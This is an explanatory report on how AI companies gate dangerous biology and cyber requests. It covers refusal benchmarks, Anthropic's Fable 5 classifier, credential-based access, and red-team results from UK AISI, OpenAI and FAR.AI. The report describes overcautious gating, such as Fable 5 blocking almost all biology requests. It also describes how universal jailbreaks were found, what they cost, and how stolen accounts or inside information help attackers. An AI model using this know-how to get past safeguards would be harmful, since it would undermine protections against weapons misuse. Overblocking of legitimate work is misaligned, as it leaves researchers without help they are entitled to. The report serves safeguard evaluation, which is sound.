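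In the most dangerous set, prompts on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed, got past nearly every model's safeguards. Even Sonnet 4.6 answered half of these prompts, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. The theme accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that each of the four strictest models let through. When companies have all overlooked the same subject, using one company's model to check another's won't help much. Yang found the same weakness in layered filters for agents.

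Marshall and colleagues also calculated how many prompts an attacker could get answered by trying several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio argues that strict gates on closed models offer little practical security if permissive open models are just as capable, and it estimates that open models are only about four months behind. This argument is weaker while a closed model is clearly ahead. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else, and a gate can withhold those until another developer catches up.

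### Scores that changed within weeks

On 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first tests, Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models with the same prompts and graders. The table shows the share of dangerous prompts each model refused.

| Model | May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

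None of the four models changed by more than about two points on the harmless prompts. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July nearly all of them did. Google had apparently added a new gate around the model that stopped many more dangerous requests with hardly any extra false positives. The declines for Grok and GPT-5.5 show that protection can also weaken within weeks, so a score is valid only for the day of the test.

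BioTIER doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because each prompt was a single message with no jailbreak technique added. SecureBio lists jailbreak testing as future work. A 96% refusal rate therefore shows only how a model responds to direct requests. A low rate is more conclusive, because an attacker who can get the answer by asking doesn't need a jailbreak. Developers can also request the prompts and could train their models on them, although the team has withheld some to detect this.

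### Fable 5's four colours

The 52 models did not include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic rerouted blocked requests to Opus 4.8 at launch (HLTH, 2026) and was sending them to Opus 5 by August. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the rerouting led to a swift backlash from AI researchers.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for starting so strictly. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and a sophisticated attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad gate let everyone else use the model in the meantime, but made it less useful to people with biology questions.

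Anthropic's diagram of the gate sorts content into four colours:

- red for clearly harmful content;
- orange for dual-use content;
- light green for content that is very likely harmless but blocked as a safety margin;
- dark green for clearly harmless content.

The colours describe a request's content but don't determine the response. The classifier has a single threshold and sends every request that crosses it to the fallback model. This includes clearly harmful requests, which the fallback model's own safeguards then have to stop. BioTIER's scheme would treat red and orange content differently by opening only the orange content to verified researchers.

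At launch, the line was so far into the green that the classifier blocked requests that were almost certainly harmless. To move it, Anthropic took the following steps:

1. Rewrite the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail.
2. Ask experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. Develop new training data from the revised constitution.
4. Retrain the classifier and check it on harmless and harmful content.

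On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that the new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework should now see far fewer fallbacks, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Research biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still hands dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

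### Whether the looser gate is still robust

The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, and harmful requests are so rare that it would be about the same whether or not the gate had become easier to beat. Suppose the old classifier triggered 1,000 fallbacks, one of them for a real attempt to get help with a weapon. If the new classifier triggers 150 and still catches that attempt, fallbacks have fallen by 85.0%. If it misses the attempt and triggers 149, they have fallen by 85.1%.

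In its announcement, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate, no number of attacks and no comparison with the old classifier.

The change could make dual-use content easier or harder to obtain. A safety margin limits what a weak jailbreak can reach, so moving the line without improving the classifier would make this content easier to obtain. But Anthropic says the classifier also became better at telling dual-use requests from harmless ones, and a better classifier can reduce both false positives and misses.

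Anthropic's earlier tests are a reason for caution. Participants found a universal jailbreak for the more lenient 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers but not for the much stricter prototype. The tests also differed in other ways, so the leniency may not explain the jailbreak.

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's biology work appears limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside groups a near-final version to examine for other risks. That criticism concerns the model's abilities, not the classifier. The main public evidence that the classifier stayed robust after the loosening is Anthropic's own statement that it still generally works.

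### Settling amber requests by identity

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a gate that checks credentials as well as text. Experts would divide a field into categories of content and choose a credential for each. The gate would classify the model's output, then check whether the user held the credential for that category. If not, it could refuse and state which one is needed, or allow a borderline answer with extra logging and review.

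In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that existing identity services would cost less than $2 per user.

Verification gives honest users a way to get answers to requests that a gate already refuses, and it takes nothing away from them. Safety then depends on how strict the check is, because someone with a false credential could get those answers too. Requiring verification for requests that gates now answer would add a burden. Wybitul estimates, based on Anthropic's usage data, that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is still 8,500 in every million, and most of the burden would probably fall on people who work in biology and medicine.

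The proposal is also meant to stop attackers from splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Attackers would need a real credential to get answers to the sensitive questions, however they worded them. Questions too ordinary to fall into a restricted category would still get through.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, borrow from the know-your-customer rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. Their proposal mainly concerns AI tools that design proteins, where software can't reliably predict whether a new design is dangerous. Its three tiers are successive checks on each user, not levels of risk:

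1. A research institution confirms the user's identity and purpose, and accepts responsibility for vetting them.
2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens, and reviewers check flagged outputs against the user's declared purpose.
3. The tool's operator monitors behaviour over time, and a person reviews the case before suspending anyone.

A researcher working on influenza vaccines, for example, may have good reason to generate something like a viral protein. The same output from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. Feldman and colleagues argue that neither identity checks nor monitoring is enough alone, since an initial identity check can't detect gradual misuse, and if users are anonymous, monitoring can't show who was responsible.

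For a chat model, an identity check helps only if the classifier recognises that a request needs one. Suppose that the gate sends 90% of an attacker's dual-use requests to the check and wrongly answers the other 10%, and that the attacker has a 2% chance of passing the check. For any one request, the chance of success is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8%

If a jailbreak raises the share of the attacker's requests answered directly to 50%, the attacker succeeds 51% of the time. Nearly all of those successes come from the classifier's misses, so even a perfect identity check would lower the rate only to 50%.

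To get round this, Wybitul suggests that developers train a model to keep its knowledge of each restricted category in a separate module, and that the system check the user's credentials whenever that module activates. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. The idea is entirely theoretical so far.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

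Anthropic already uses a version of this approach. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, described the programme as invite-only in September 2026, but researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The programme loosens the safeguards without removing them, so a verified user should still be unable to get the most dangerous content, which is close to what BioTIER recommends.

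Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers. Anthropic says it checked whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. Security matters because someone else could get hold of a trustworthy laboratory's login if the laboratory protected it poorly.

### Stolen accounts, false credentials and insiders

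A verified account gives access to most or all of the amber tier, so an attacker who steals one gains something like a universal jailbreak for dual-use content. The operator can close a stolen account much faster than it can retrain a classifier, but it first has to notice the theft.

An attacker could also invent a credential. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists access based on a user's identity and context as an experimental measure and warns that reliable verification can be complex. Asking an institution to vouch for each user makes a forged certificate less useful, but an attacker may then try to deceive the institution or break into its systems.

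Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. Marshall and colleagues point out that verifying intent is a different problem from verifying identity. Monitoring could catch a supposed mitochondria researcher who starts designing viral proteins, but it would be much less likely to catch an influenza researcher whose harmful project looked like the approved one.

There appear to be no public figures on how often any of these failures occurs with AI tools for biology. Marshall and colleagues name credential sharing and spoofing as challenges but give no rates. They also say nobody has systematically deployed verification by institution for AI biosecurity. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets and other sources for leaked credentials, but it gives no count of what they have found.

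Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had found examples where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. Some people were sceptical, and even if the claim is right, it concerns misuse in general and doesn't show how often verified access fails.

### Researchers without an institution

Under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, an independent researcher could find an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would have to vet the researcher and could lose its own standing if the researcher misused the tool, so it would have little reason to sponsor a stranger. Feldman and colleagues also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. A capable researcher with few contacts could therefore be denied access and also be considered a risk because an institution turned them down.

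They reply that unaffiliated people have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, and that most designs need laboratory work to have any effect. This is persuasive for specialised design tools, but less so for a general model that restricts dual-use requests across virology, toxicology and molecular design, because a small company or an independent analyst with no laboratory may have a legitimate question in those fields.

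Certificates create a similar problem between countries, because some researchers live where the required certificate doesn't exist. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving these researchers manually in the meantime. He also warns that linking real names to sensitive questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks, which would affect every verified user. None of the proposals includes an estimate of how many legitimate researchers would be shut out.

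A researcher who can't get verified can still use Fable 5 for ordinary biology and Opus 5 for the rest. They lose Fable 5's advantage over Opus 5 on dual-use work, which Anthropic considers large enough to justify the gate.

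## OpenAI's safeguards under testing by the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI uses the same gate design for cybersecurity and biology, and loosens it for users whose work it has verified. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on GPT-5.5 and more of them in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. Its experts often needed only hours to find one, but they had information about the gate that ordinary attackers lack, so these times are only a rough guide to how long a real attack would take.

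### Topic first, then danger

GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the gate around them scans every conversation in two steps:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. If it concerns neither, the conversation skips the next step.
2. A safety reasoner, which is a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy, decides which kind of threat the reply belongs to, if any. The gate blocks replies in the high-risk categories.

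Constitutional Classifiers++ also has two stages, but its first stage screens for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's screens for subject matter. Even an ordinary question about firewalls should therefore get OpenAI's second, closer check. This takes more computing, but an attacker has to hide what the conversation is about to avoid that check, which is probably harder than making the conversation look harmless.

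Sol and Terra also have probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers. If a probe finds signs that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Luna, the cheapest version, has no probes.

The pause is an amber response that a user might notice. An attacker who sees a reply stop and then resume could work out that the request was close to being blocked, whereas Anthropic's second check gives no such clue.

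OpenAI tested the two steps together on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic. The table shows the share of high-risk examples that the gate caught.

| Subject | Checking the prompt | Checking the reply | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts an example as caught if the gate flags either the prompt or the reply. If so, and if the two checks missed examples independently, the gate would have missed about 1% of the biology examples and 5% of the cyber examples, but it missed 5% and 19%. On cyber, checking both the prompt and the reply catches less than one percentage point more of the examples than checking the reply alone. Miss rates in everyday use may be lower because OpenAI chose hard cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside these figures.

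The gate also blocks some dual-use work for users without special access. In cybersecurity, this includes large-scale automated searches for flaws and chaining exploits. In biology, it includes help with certain laboratory problems, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. The increase could come from catching more attacks, blocking more harmless security work, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards will affect harmless users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. This fallback is like Anthropic's, except that the user chooses whether to use it.

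### Stricter and looser gates for different accounts

OpenAI also tracks what each account does over time. When an account reaches a set level of risk, for example through repeated attempts to chain exploits, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

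GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, extends this to the model's own behaviour. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that rules out most of the dual-use cyber work it normally allows. OpenAI turns this boundary on for accounts it considers high risk, and lets its monitors look at more context for those users. The same request can therefore be green for one user and red for another. These measures should help against someone who spreads a harmful task over many chats in one account, but presumably not against someone who opens a new account for each piece.

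OpenAI loosens its restrictions for verified defenders through Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue reduces the restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built that model from Sol to be better at finding unknown flaws and to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use tasks.

The effect of Blue is very large. OpenAI measured the share of security tasks that each model completed with and without it:

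| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing code that shows a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. These figures show how much an honest tester loses under the standard gate and how much an attacker would gain from a stolen Blue account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Blue.

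OpenAI's descriptions of Blue don't quite agree. In its announcement of the wider programme, OpenAI says that Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. In the Astra card, it says that trusted access keeps the monitoring and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, which fits the card's description, but the model's own refusals could also explain the low figure.

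### Six hours against GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak took six hours to develop.

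The Decoder says OpenAI "flagged" the queries, which could suggest that the gate had caught them. Digital Watch says OpenAI supplied them, which makes more sense for a jailbreak that got past the gate. The Decoder also overstates the finding by claiming in its subheading that the jailbreak bypassed every safeguard. The queries were all about cybersecurity, so the result doesn't show that the biology safeguards failed.

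OpenAI responded to the jailbreak by updating the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. According to The Decoder, the problem was in the deployed version. If so, the public may also have been using a faulty gate, which would be more serious than a fault in a copy made for testers. Either way, no public evidence shows that the updates worked.

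### New jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

In each round of testing on GPT-5.6, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. OpenAI discloses that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber in every round up to the launch, and that they "were often developed within hours". Some let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding flaws and building exploits, and did not seem to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

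OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or how long each one took. Those times would help show whether the patches made the gate harder to break in general, since each round should then have taken longer than the one before. The only public result is that the Institute still succeeded after each set of changes.

The long tasks matter because OpenAI designed the cyber gate on the assumption that attackers can't easily complete them. OpenAI reasons that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn will need exponentially more effort. It therefore worries less about narrow jailbreaks.

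The argument depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose that each turn gets past the gate with probability p. The chance of getting through n turns without being blocked is

p^n

At p = 95% and n = 100, that is about 0.6%. But if the attacker can simply retry a blocked turn, each turn takes 1/p attempts on average, and the whole task takes

n/p ≈ 105 attempts

If the attacker can continue after a block, the effort required grows only in proportion to the length of the task. It grows exponentially if a single block ends the attack, for instance because OpenAI closes the account and the attacker has to start again. The account checks are therefore essential to OpenAI's argument. A universal jailbreak that works throughout a long task avoids this exponential growth, because it brings p, the chance that each step gets through, close to 1 and leaves little for the account checks to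 detect.

By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. The card contains no confirmation from UK AISI that the final fixes worked, so OpenAI released two models in a row without public, independent evidence that the fixes were effective. UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

### 700,000 hours of automated search

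OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That figure doesn't include any work by UK AISI, and computing hours aren't comparable with the hours its experts spent.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps:

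| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, early version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises used against Claude Opus 4. The early safeguards still prevented about 88% of what the jailbroken model could otherwise have done. The fixes then stopped this attack completely, but the 0% result covers only one known attack, as does Anthropic's 99% figure for Amazon's technique.

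The search may have found weaker attacks than UK AISI's experts did. Its best attack succeeded on a tenth of tasks before the fixes, while UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks that worked on long tasks. However, OpenAI doesn't report a comparable success rate for UK AISI's jailbreaks or say whether the search had already found any of them.

OpenAI had already published the figure of 700,000 hours in its card for the GPT-5.6 preview on 26 June, so the figure can't show how much searching took place in the two weeks before the full release. The final card's opening summary mentions the computing hours but not the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found, which appear only in the safeguards section near the end.

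Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch, a firmer claim than it makes about UK AISI's jailbreaks.

### What the testers could see

UK AISI had much more information than a member of the public. On GPT-5.6, it could read the chain of thought that the safety reasoner writes before it decides. It also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and saw each classifier's label immediately.

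The Institute had even more freedom in earlier work on biology. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the Institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their usual protections, and internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement during the tests so that the Institute could examine parts of the system separately.

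This kind of access can save a lot of time. Suppose a request has to pass three checks, and for each check, one of 20 variations works. A tester who can see which check blocked the request can work on one check at a time and needs at most 60 tries. A tester who sees only a refusal might have to try up to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. Real checks aren't this simple, but the example shows why six hours with inside information could correspond to a much longer search without it.

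Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, and they may know less about jailbreaking than the Institute's experts. For all these reasons, the test results may overstate the danger from a typical attacker.

UK AISI's tests may understate how easily a patient or well-funded attacker could get past OpenAI's safeguards. UK AISI has limited staff and must work to a release date, while attackers can keep trying as long as the model is available. Many people can search for a jailbreak at once, and only one of them has to find it and share it. Attackers can also use a narrow jailbreak that gets them the one answer they need, which testers looking for universal jailbreaks might not count.

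Giving testers this access is still sensible because it helps OpenAI find weaknesses before attackers do. But because the testers had inside information, their time is closer to a minimum for equally skilled outsiders than to an estimate of how long most attackers would need.

### From minutes to hours

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that the time its experts needed to find universal jailbreaks had risen from minutes to hours. This was an improvement because it rules out many casual attackers. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results are also in hours, so they show no further increase on that scale.

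These times depend heavily on the subject of the requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a cyber jailbreak that takes six hours may be a sign of progress even if an earlier biology jailbreak took just as long.

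OpenAI notes that its private red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. If UK AISI's testers do too, an unchanged time could mean that the gate has improved at about the same rate as the testers.

OpenAI's stated aim is that an attacker should need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. A few hours of expert work with inside information is a weak basis for claiming that it has succeeded. Speed of repair can make up for some of this. Suppose that an attacker takes H hours to find a jailbreak, uses it until OpenAI closes it D hours later, and then begins again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

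D / (D + H)

| Hours to find (H) | Hours to close (D) | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 48 | 89% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 48 | 6 | 11% |

These figures are invented, and they assume that every new jailbreak takes as long to find as the last. They show that quick patches help much more when jailbreaks are slow to find. OpenAI has a rapid-response team, but it can only patch a jailbreak it knows about, and a careful attacker has no reason to report one.

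### GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into making the model itself resist jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each model refused without help from the surrounding gate.

| Attack prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI also used the cyber figures in its account of how it prepared Astra for release. The comparison with Sol exaggerates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier models, which partly explains Sol's low scores. Astra's high scores are more informative, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers who adapt over several turns.

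Most of the gate stayed the same. OpenAI retested it with cyber jailbreaks from earlier rounds and systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits. This is a demanding test, and a jailbreak could fail it but still obtain prohibited advice. New automated searches found jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added fixes for them.

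One measured part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing. This is lower than the figure for GPT-5.6, but it excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and the newer attackers are more efficient, so OpenAI did not necessarily search less.

Four private organisations also tested Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Under those criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock prohibited behaviour and leave the model capable enough to do the relevant tasks. The testers got feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Unlike the GPT-5.6 card, the Astra card doesn't mention giving testers the safety reasoner's chain of thought, so Astra's testers may have had less information.

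The safeguards section of the Astra card reports no jailbreak test by UK AISI. This is an important gap because the Institute broke the gate in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI classifies Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. The private tests are encouraging, but they can't show whether the Institute's experts would still have broken the gate within hours.

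SecureBio, an outside tester, ran its BioTIER biology prompts against Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, so it answered about half as many of them. It also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. Like SecureBio's earlier results, these don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Without the gate, Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber attack prompts and Luna refused 87.5%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

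### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the next versions of Astra and Sol, in which the earlier improvement in robustness didn't continue. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's disclosure that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in its tests, and that it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. He welcomes the plain admission but considers the problem only partly mitigated.

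If the adjustment makes the models refuse more, it works like a safety margin without making them better at recognising attacks, and some honest users will probably get more refusals. The setback also means that tests of the original Astra are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two models have similar names and safeguards.

OpenAI also tightened trusted access. According to the passages thezvi quotes, it planned to launch GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced cyber refusals only for the smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red. Defenders with only Blue access would therefore have to do their more sensitive work on an older model.

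## FAR.AI's leaderboard: the same attacks on several companies' models

The jailbreak tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's gates used different testers, questions and definitions of success, so the gates can't be ranked by their results. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

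### How the test worked

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and it adapted these because companies often patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. Twenty-three of the techniques contain the harmful request. The others add something to the request (such as a false claim of authority), change its form (for example, by encoding it) or follow up with a fixed second message.

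These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. It then tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it tested in three rounds:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per domain, and keep it for that domain if at least four succeed.
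2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Try the remaining ones on all 72 requests, and count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75%.

This is an easier standard to meet than Anthropic's in its 2025 tests, where a universal jailbreak had to get every question answered.

An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it passed automated checks for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the checks counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the totals are probably too low. The missed successes probably don't explain the scores of zero, because the human labellers found no real jailbreak in 200 randomly chosen answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

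| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that worked (of 500) | Total | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The red-teamer's choices made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But many combinations share techniques, so the 448 jailbreaks don't represent 448 separate weaknesses.

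### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find just one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests it on about a hundred only if at least half of those succeed. The expected cost is

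cost = c × a × N × r

where c is the price of one attempt, a is the average number of attempts per combination, N is the number of combinations the attacker goes through before one works, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. The correction is needed because ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated tricks.

Suppose that an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first screen, one in 50 is a universal jailbreak, and r is 1.5. Confirming a jailbreak takes 103 attempts, including the first eight, so the average number of attempts per combination is a = 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5. The cost is then 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. Without the screen it would be about $155. The team's real estimates show a similar saving. For chemical requests on Grok, screening cuts the cost from $719 to $102.

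When a search finds nothing, there is no average to calculate. The team can only estimate how rare a working combination must be. If a share q of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − q)^1000

If q is 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is about 5%. So after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in a thousand work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 from a limit of this kind and did not spend it. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no working combination. They list the same figure for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, although their formula would give different limits for models with different prices, so it is only a rough guide.

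If the sample was representative, a share below 0.3% means that up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work.

The dollar figures cover only the use of the models, not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or replacing accounts that a company closes. An attacker who starts from nothing would pay more than $58, and one who copies a jailbreak from a forum would pay less.

### Where Grok and Gemini held

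Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The next table compares the estimated cost for a careful attacker with the share of technical requests without a jailbreak that each company blocked before the model began to answer.

| Domain | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: cost | Grok: blocked | Grok: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical | 2.8% | $307 | 38.9% | $102 |
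| Biological | 97.2% | >$14,200 | 80.6% | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 2.8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Both models resisted the attacks in the one domain where the company used an outer gate to block most requests. Gemini's gate was probably new, since SecureBio's biology tests found no sign of one in May. This is good evidence that an outer gate stops common attacks, because it compares the same model with and without one. It isn't conclusive, since a company that builds a biology gate may also train its model harder to refuse biology requests.

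Grok's partial gate gave much less protection. It blocked well over a third of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was still Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by this estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in every domain, although OpenAI blocked only 2.8% of the technical chemical requests at this stage, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the rest.

Claude Fable 5 blocked all 360 plain requests before the model answered. Anthropic had set a very wide safety margin at the time. The test included no harmless requests, so a gate that refused everything would have tied for first place, and the results don't show how much of Claude Fable 5's robustness came from blocking too much.

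### Why experts still broke GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its pre-launch tests, often within hours. FAR.AI tested the model a few days after launch and found none. OpenAI had worked on fixes for UK AISI's jailbreaks by then, but the results probably differ mainly because the two groups used different methods.

FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and didn't use refusals to design better ones. UK AISI's experts could study each refusal, and they had inside information about the gate. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, including an automated method that UK AISI researchers had published in February, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the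 test as hard as possible.

FAR.AI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while UK AISI's experts developed one in six hours. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, that is $1,800 of labour, far below $14,200. The two results don't conflict, because the $14,200 applies only to a random search through FAR.AI's combinations, not to every way of breaking the model.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

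FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with the five kinds of harm. Because the standard has the same limits as the test, an adaptive attacker may still easily break a model that meets it. Failing the standard means that attackers can break the model using techniques that other companies already stop.

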